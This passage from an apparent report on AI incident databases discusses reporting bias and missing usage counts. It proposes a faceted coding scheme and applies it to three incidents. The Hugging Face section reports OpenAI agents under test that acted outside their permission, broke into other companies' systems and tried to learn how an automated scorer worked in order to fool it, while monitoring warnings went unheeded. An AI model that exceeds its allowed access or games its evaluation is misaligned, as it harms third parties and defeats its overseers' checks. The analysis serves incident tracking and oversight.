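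An analyst can at least calculate how far a recorded share could be from the true one. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using bounds of a kind associated with the economist Charles Manski. If a category makes up a share s of the recorded incidents, and a fraction ρ of all incidents is missing, the true share lies between s(1 − ρ) and s(1 − ρ) + ρ. Malicious actors account for 28.6% of the AIID's 988 coded incidents. If half of all incidents are missing, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 64%. If nine in ten are missing, the range is 3% to 93%. Narrowing these ranges requires evidence about the missing incidents, which coding the recorded ones in more detail does not provide.

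The mix of incidents varies considerably with the news sources. In RiskNet, which draws about two-thirds of its usable reports from a commercial collection of Chinese news, 18% of the classifications concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The AIID's published counts imply at most about six such incidents out of 988, or 0.6%. Both databases use MIT's categories, but RiskNet allows several labels per incident and assigns them with a different model. These coding differences explain some of the gap, but a thirtyfold difference probably also reflects what the two sets of sources cover.

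The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. A fall in reports of chatbot errors could mean that chatbots have improved or that editors have lost interest.

### No count of the systems in use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous a system is. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the share of uses that cause harm and the share of those harms that get recorded. If use triples and recorded incidents double, the system has become safer per use, provided that reporting hasn't changed.

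Something like this may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AIID, and from eight to 77 in the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and other data to estimate that users in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in the first year and 4 million in the second, so the rate fell from 60% to 33% even as the total rose. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and under the researchers' own model there was only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

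Self-driving cars allow a better check, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's incidents. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. Some difference is expected, since the AIID also includes cases from elsewhere and leaves out minor bumps that no journalist covers. Still, a rise or fall in the AIID's monthly count is a poor guide to how many collisions there were.

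Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of AIID incidents was flat. The rate per million miles driven appeared to fall, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues had no equivalent of miles driven for deepfakes, so they used the number of stars that programmers gave to eight software projects on GitHub, which measures interest in the tools rather than how many fakes people make with them.

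The OECD uses all AI news as another denominator and notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of it. This corrects for growing press interest in AI, but more coverage of product launches and share prices could lower the share even in a year when AI did more harm.

The companies that run the systems hold most of the missing numbers. A bank knows how many loan applications its model processed, and a hospital can count the scans its software read. They may also have logs of errors that staff caught in time, which *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends obtaining directly from them. An analyst who knows only that a system missed 12 tumours can't tell whether it is an excellent system that thousands of hospitals use or a poor one that a single hospital tried for a month. Knowing the number of scans would let the analyst calculate a rate.

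## A faceted scheme built from the evidence and applied to three incidents

The editors of an incident database can organise the material they already read, but they cannot make companies publish how often people use their systems. The scheme below illustrates one way to organise that material. No database has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on a large set of records.

### Five tests for a facet

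A dimension should pass five tests before every coder has to fill it in:

1. One characteristic of division. Every value answers the same question about the same unit.
2. Answerable from available reports. A coder with only public sources can usually choose something other than "unknown".
3. Acceptable agreement. Coders who work separately reach an alpha of at least 0.67, the lowest figure Krippendorff allows for tentative conclusions.
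4. New information. The answer does not already follow from the definition of a value in another facet.
5. A real user question. Somebody needs the answer for a search, a count or a decision.

The day of the week would pass the first four tests and fail the fifth. A list that fails the first test can often be fixed by splitting it. A dimension that fails only the second test may still be worth recording where the sources allow.

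The verdicts in the table use these terms. A facet has its own list of values, and analysts use it to count records. A role is the part someone played. A qualifier adds detail to a single failure, harm or role and means little on its own. Coders may skip an optional field. "Untested" means that nobody has published a usable agreement figure for AI incidents.

| Candidate | One principle? | In the reports? | Do coders agree? | New information? | Who needs it? | Verdict |
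|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System task | Yes | Nearly always | Untested | Yes | Developers | Facet |
| Technology | After splitting | Seldom | Untested | Partly | Researchers | Optional field |
| Sector | Yes | Usually | Untested | Yes | Sector regulators | Facet |
| Autonomy | Yes | Often | Untested | Yes | Designers of human oversight | Qualifier of a failure |
| Lifecycle stage | After redefinition | Usually | Untested | Yes | Legislators | Qualifier of a failure |
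| Observed failure | Yes | Usually | Untested | Yes | Developers and testers | Facet |
| Cause | After splitting | Seldom | Borderline | Yes | Engineers | Optional field |
| Human intent | Yes, for a single act | Sometimes | Doubtful | Yes | Police | Qualifier of a role |
| Harm type | After splitting | Usually | Tentatively | Yes | Nearly all users | Facet |
| Harm realisation | Yes | Usually | Not yet | Yes | Anyone who counts harms | Facet, on probation |
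| Severity | Yes, within a harm type | Sometimes | Untested | Yes | Regulators | Qualifier of a harm |
| Harmed party | Yes, apart from entity type | Usually | Untested | Yes | Victims' groups | Role |
| Place | Yes | Usually | Untested | Yes | National regulators | Qualifier of a harm |
| Time | Yes | Usually, but roughly | Untested | Yes | Anyone who studies trends | Facet |
| Response | Yes | Often only later | Varies by value | Yes | Policymakers | Optional field |

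The many untested cells are the weakest part of the scheme. A pilot would have to fill them before anyone relied on the verdicts.

### Reasons for the verdicts

System task is a facet because reports nearly always mention what the system was for. Coders record only the task in which the failure happened. They code a chatbot under "hold a conversation" and a deepfake tool under "generate images, audio or video", because a reporter can see what a system did without knowing its design. The technology field covers designs such as transformers. Few reports mention these, so the field is optional and has broad parent terms such as "neural network" for coders who don't know the specific design.

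The sector facet records the industry in which someone used the system's output, based on the United Nations list of industries. For time, the core requires only the date on which harm began or could have begun. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's draft form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also mention marking dates as known, estimated or unknown, an option the scheme adopts.

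The values for observed failure are worded abstractly so that they fit very different systems: "missed something present", "reported something that does not exist", "produced unsafe advice or content", "acted outside its permission", "stopped working" and "worked as its user intended". The last is for deepfake scams and other misuse in which nothing malfunctioned. Treating similar people differently is not on the list because it is already a harm type. If it were also a failure value, every case of discrimination would link the two facets.

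Harm type records only what the party lost. The values are life, physical health, mental health, liberty, money, property, privacy, reputation, equal treatment, control of data or computer systems, a healthy environment, and a shared public good such as a fair election. Content such as misinformation goes under failure instead, and the right violated goes in an optional field.

The harm realisation facet has the values "occurred", "prevented" and "possible". It fails the third test on the evidence so far, because coders in the child-safety study agreed too rarely on a similar but cruder flag. The scheme includes the facet provisionally because every count of harms depends on it, and coders should test the separate values early.

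Including lifecycle stage also needs justifying, because nearly every record will have the value "in use". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. People can find such cases only if coders checked the stage of every incident. Lifecycle stage is defined as the system's stage when it failed, so a failure in a released product counts as "in use" even if an old programming error caused it.

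Severity, place, autonomy and intent are qualifiers because one incident can have several values for each. For example, a scam may ruin a pensioner in Spain and cost a bank in Ireland a few hundred euros. Autonomy describes how the system operated during the event, and intent describes one party's act. Cause and response are optional because outsiders rarely know the cause, and responses such as apologies, fines and lawsuits often come months after an editor creates the record. The scheme lists technical and organisational causes separately.

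### One record with linked rows

Each incident has one record, with further rows for every failure, harm and party:

| Row | One for each | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Event | Sector; start date | End date; date of discovery; related incidents |
| Failure | Thing a system did wrong, or misuse it served | Task; observed failure; lifecycle stage | Autonomy; technology; causes |
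| Harm | Kind of loss to one party | Harm type; harm realisation | Severity; number affected; place; right at issue |
| Party | Role that an entity played | Role; type of entity | Name; intent; response |

The roles are developer, deployer, misuser, harmed party, "acted on the output" and "intervened". "Intervened" covers people like the bank staff who stopped the romance scam in Taiwan. Each harm row links to the party that suffered the harm and the failure that caused it.

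Keeping one record per incident requires a rule for merging duplicates. The OECD's monitor listed the Hugging Face break-in at least three times. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 21 July. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) followed on 25 July and dates the attack to 11–13 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) appeared on 26 July and dates the attack to 22 July, after OpenAI had taken responsibility.

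Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate events for their registry of agent incidents and reduced them to 487 by merging duplicates. They give a whole campaign one record. They record the disclosure of a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately only when the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of harm. An incident database could adopt both rules.

### Missing answers and uncertain causes

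Coders can use one of three special values when no ordinary value fits. They enter "unknown" when the sources don't give the answer, and "other" when the list lacks the right value, which they then describe in words. They enter "not applicable" when the question has no answer for that row, such as which right is at issue when a robot dents a parked car. A blank means that nobody has coded the field yet.

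Kumar and colleagues keep similar distinctions. Their security codes apply only to software agents, so they marked 36 records "out of scope" instead of leaving the field empty. If a source does not mention safeguards, they code the safeguards as unknown rather than assuming there were none.

Each cause has a status and a named source. A cause is "established" if an investigator with access to the system or its records found it, and "proposed" if someone suggested it without such access. "Under investigation" and "investigated, not found" cover the remaining cases that someone has looked into.

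*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) sorts claims about the break-in into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. The first three describe how well the evidence supports a claim. A corrected claim can also be confirmed, because "corrected" describes the claim's history. The faceted scheme therefore does not use "corrected" as a status and instead keeps old answers with their dates.

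### The mistranslated post

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him, questioned him for several hours and let him go.

| Row | Required answers | Optional answers |
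|---|---|---|
| Incident | Public administration; 17 October 2017 (known) | End and discovery dates: unknown |
| Failure | Translation; reported something that does not exist; in use | Autonomy: no human involved. Technology: unknown. Technical cause: dialect too rare in the training data (proposed by AIID annotators). Organisational cause: unknown |
| Harm | Liberty; occurred | Several hours; one person; West Bank. Right at issue: liberty |
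| Party 1 | Developer; company | Facebook. Intent: none reported |
| Party 2 | Deployer; company | Facebook. Intent: none reported. Response: apology |
| Party 3 | Acted on the output; public authority | Israeli police. Intent: meant to arrest him, on a mistaken belief. Response: release |
| Party 4 | Harmed party; individual | Construction worker |

The police are the main addition. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 72*, the Japanese version of its page on the case, names Facebook as developer and deployer, and lists the man and three wider groups of Facebook users as harmed. It has no entry for the police. In one of the database's taxonomies, an early version from CSET, public-sector deployment is marked "no" and the system's autonomy is rated "high". Both values are correct for the translation software, but they wouldn't lead a reader to the officers who decided to arrest the man.

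The sector is the most arguable code. The scheme's rule puts this incident under public administration, where the output caused harm, but an analyst who studies social media would expect to find it under information and communication, because Facebook ran the system. "Mistranslated" would also be a more natural description than "reported something that does not exist", but the task code already records that the system was translating, and the more abstract value captures what alarmed the police, which was a threat the man never made.

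Organisational cause is harder to code. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a report in the newspaper Haaretz that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The coder enters "unknown" for this field because the quoted report mentions no police rule or other reason to expect such a check, though many readers would call its absence the cause. The coder mentions the officers in the free-text description.

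The details are also less well supported than the 26 attached reports suggest. NDTV reported that police confirmed only a mistaken arrest on suspicion of incitement and would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's account. One of the 26 reports is about a different event, in which a highway officer in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

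The false fraud accusations against Dutch families did several kinds of damage, so the record needs five harm rows:

| Row | Required answers | Optional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Public administration; 2013 (estimated, year only) | End date: unknown. Discovery: 2018 |
| Failure | Scoring cases for risk; reported something that does not exist; in use | Autonomy and technology: unknown. Technical cause: second nationality as a risk factor (established). Organisational causes: harsh recovery rules and ignored warnings (proposed by Amnesty International) |
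| Harm 1 | Money; occurred | Debts of up to six figures; over 20,000 parents; Netherlands |
| Harm 2 | Equal treatment; occurred | Number: unknown; Netherlands. Right at issue: non-discrimination |
| Harm 3 | Mental health; occurred | Number: unknown; Netherlands |
| Harm 4 | Life; occurred | Number: unknown; Netherlands. Link to the failure: uncertain |
| Harm 5 | Other (children taken into foster care); occurred | Number: unknown; Netherlands |
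| Party 1 | Developer; unknown | Name: unknown |
| Party 2 | Deployer; public authority | Dutch tax authority. Response: regulator's fine; cabinet resigned |
| Party 3 | Acted on the output; public authority | Dutch tax authority. Intent: meant to recover money, on a mistaken belief |
| Party 4 | Harmed party; families | Mostly low-income; ethnic minorities disproportionately affected |

Sources disagree about when the scandal began and how large it was. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Report 1404*, a copy of a Vice article, refers to 26,000 innocent families since 2013. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British legal charity JUSTICE, refers to more than 20,000 parents over more than a decade, which would put the start in 2011 or earlier. Because one figure counts families and the other counts parents, they cannot be treated as a range. The AIID's own date, as Hoffmann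 and Frase cite it, is 1 September 2018, at least five years after the harm began. The editor's choice of date would considerably change where the scandal appears on a chart of incidents by year.

The algorithm's share of the harm is just as uncertain. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International blames racial profiling in the system's design. But its *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also describes rigid interpretations of the law, ruthless recovery policies and officials who failed to act when people raised the alarm. Even a missing signature could lead to an accusation of fraud. Under gentler rules, many families flagged by the same risk model might instead have received a letter asking for the signature.

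OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that couples separated and some people died by suicide. The deaths belong in an account of the scandal, but it is unclear whether they should count as deaths caused by AI. Recording the link as uncertain lets an analyst calculate that total with or without them.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* lists the tax authority as a harmed party alongside the families. The scheme instead treats what happened to the tax authority as a response. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, according to a student thesis by Ligthart, and the cabinet resigned in early 2021. If fines counted as harms, a regulator that punished more companies would make AI look more harmful.

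### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026 also reached other systems, so the record needs four harm rows:

| Row | Required answers | Optional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Information and communication; 9 July 2026 (known) | End date: unknown. Discovery: before 16 July by Hugging Face; 20 July by OpenAI |
| Failure | Carrying out multi-step tasks; acted outside its permission; under test | Autonomy: no human direction. Technology: large language models. Technical causes: cheating for reward; persistence on apparently impossible tasks (both established). Organisational cause: missed warning signs (established) |
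| Harm 1 | Control of data or systems; occurred | To Hugging Face. Severity: some internal data and credentials |
| Harm 2 | Control of data or systems; occurred | To Hugging Face customers. Number: five datasets |
| Harm 3 | Control of data or systems; occurred | To a customer of the cloud platform Modal |
| Harm 4 | Control of data or systems; occurred | To OpenAI. Severity: part of its research infrastructure |
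| Parties 1–3 | Developer, deployer and harmed party; company | OpenAI. Intent: none. Response: isolated the model and delayed training |
| Party 4 | Harmed party; company | Hugging Face. Response: rebuilt systems and informed law enforcement |
| Party 5 | Harmed party; unknown | Hugging Face customers |
| Party 6 | Harmed party; unknown | Modal customer |

The start date depends on which victim the coder considers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* uses 11 July, which its editor inferred from Hugging Face's account of a weekend intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent taking control of the Modal customer's application on 9 July. The scheme dates an incident from its first harm, so the start date is 9 July.

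Harm 2 shows why the database should keep old answers. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. The first OECD entry reported that no customer data had been stolen. By August, Dubach was reporting that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently related to the test. An editor who overwrote "unknown" with "no" and then "yes" would erase the record of what readers could have known in July.

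The agents' motive is partly in dispute. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research firms, instead found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both accounts fit the code "cheating for reward", so it is safer to record than either explanation. The evidence for persistence is stronger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

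The organisational cause meets the stricter rule for missing safeguards. The expected safeguard was OpenAI's own monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Intent is still awkward to record in the faceted scheme. MIT's causal taxonomy allows the combination "AI" and "intentional", which would suit agents that pursued a plan for days. The scheme allows only people and organisations as parties, so the agents' aims appear under cause. Researchers who study scheming by AI systems might reasonably want a field for what an agent was trying to do, and they could add one as an extension.

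### What the three records can answer

| Question | Incidents found | Fields that find them |
|---|---|---|
| When did a public authority act on a false AI output? | Mistranslated post; Dutch scandal | Observed failure, role and entity type |
| When did a system under test harm outsiders? | Hugging Face break-in | Lifecycle stage and roles |
| Which deployers were also harmed? | Hugging Face break-in | Two roles for one entity |
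| Who lost money? | Dutch families | Harm type and linked party |

The first question shows the largest gain over a flat list. MIT's main domains place the mistranslated post under system failures and the Dutch scandal under discrimination, so nobody browsing by domain would see them together. A list that allows several labels does a little better. The AI Incident Database now shows additional subdomains from its automated classifier. For the Dutch case, these include "lack of capability or robustness", the main subdomain of the mistranslated post. Searching for that subdomain would return both incidents, along with every crash and crude chatbot error filed under it. Neither label indicates that officials acted on the result.

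The second question matters to lawmakers. According to GovAI, California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That may be because its coded harms include no death or injury. A legislator could use the same fields to find other incidents that a new threshold would cover.

These results overstate how well the scheme works, because its values were chosen with these well-known cases in mind. Three incidents are also too few to show how often a new one would be classified as "other". A fairer test would have coders who did not help design the scheme classify a random sample of recent incidents.

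A count can still be useful when some codes are debatable, as long as coders flag them. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 33% of the events in which an agent had acted. The share was 32% when they excluded records with a debatable causal role. When they instead reassigned all of those records to make the share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%. An incident database could publish the same kind of range for its sector counts, which include debatable cases like the mistranslated post.

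### A default order

When a form or a printed list has room for only one heading, the default order of the facets is harm type, harmed party, sector, task and observed failure. The heading for the Dutch scandal is "money – families – public administration – scoring cases for risk – reported something that does not exist".

Putting sector first would bring the two government cases together, and it would also suit a national audit of public services. But the sector of the mistranslated post is open to argument, so two careful editors could file the same incident in different parts of the list. Non-specialists who use an incident database also mostly want to know who was hurt and how. A health regulator can still filter for its own sector, whichever facet comes first.

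Putting harm first does require a rule for incidents with several harms. The simplest rule is to list the incident under each harm and publish the number of incidents separately. If the database allows only one heading per incident, the editor chooses the most serious harm whose link to the failure is not in doubt. Without that condition, the Dutch scandal would appear under "life" because of the harm that is hardest to trace to the algorithm. Ranking harms by seriousness is a value judgement, and the database should publish its ranking.

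### What each extra facet costs

The number of required answers grows with the number of rows. The mistranslated post needs 15, the Dutch scandal 23 and the break-in 25, not counting the links between rows. Suppose an average incident needs 20 answers and each takes 20 seconds once the coder has read the reports. Coding the AIID's 1,700 incidents would then take about 190 hours, and coding the OECD monitor's 30 new entries would take more than three hours a day. If searching for causes and responses to fill in the optional fields added 15 minutes per incident, the AIID would need another 425 hours and the OECD monitor another seven and a half hours a day. Language models could draft most of the answers, but people would still have to check a sample for every facet.

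Much of that extra time would go to fields that end up marked "unknown". Pittaras and McGregor warned early on that manual technical annotation takes a lot of work. Kumar and colleagues created fields for financial loss, the agent's authority and whether anyone could reverse its actions, but found that too few sources covered them to support any analysis. Checking that a report omits the size of a loss takes a coder nearly as long as recording the figure. After the first few hundred records, editors should drop any optional field that is nearly always unknown, unless a law or a new source is likely to make the information available.

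Even when every field is complete, some combinations of values are too rare to show much. With about 20 sectors and 12 harm types, the AIID's incidents would average only seven per combination. Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem even with two much shorter lists. They divided 336 events by four levels of autonomy and four routes to disclosure, an average of 21 per combination. But agents that needed human approval had only one attack observed in the wild and one failure without an adversary. Because both caused real harm, a chart of the percentage of harmful events would show 100% for each, so a database should always show the counts as well.

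### A small core and optional extensions

| | Core | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Sector, start date, task, observed failure, lifecycle stage, harm type, harm realisation, and parties with their roles | Causes, autonomy, technology, severity, place, intent, response and the right at issue |
| Who codes it | The database's editors, for every incident | Specialists, for a defined set of incidents |
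| Best use | Search, counts and comparisons across the database | Detailed questions about a subject or sector |
| Main weakness | Leaves out why the incident happened and how bad it was | Covers only some incidents |

A larger core would in principle let researchers answer more questions, but editors who fall behind leave gaps in every field. This has already happened at the AIID, where some taxonomies cover only part of the collection. With a small core, researchers can compare any two core facets across the whole database.

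Omitting severity is a considerable drawback. The core treats life and physical health as separate harm types, which preserves the most important distinction, but it cannot rank financial harms, so a fifty-dollar loss counts the same as one that ruins a family. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that details such as the number of people harmed may suit a follow-up report better than an initial one, because they are hard to assess early. That is a good reason to leave them out of the first coding and to reopen serious cases after six months or a year.

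Extensions are more useful when their makers choose the incidents by a rule. If specialists code the causes of whichever cases interest them, nobody can generalise from the results. Coding a random sample of 300 AIID incidents would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, and would estimate the share of the database's incidents in any category to within about six percentage points. A hospital regulator might instead code every health incident. Each extension should publish which incidents it covers and when they were coded, so that readers don't mistake an incident outside that set for one with missing information.
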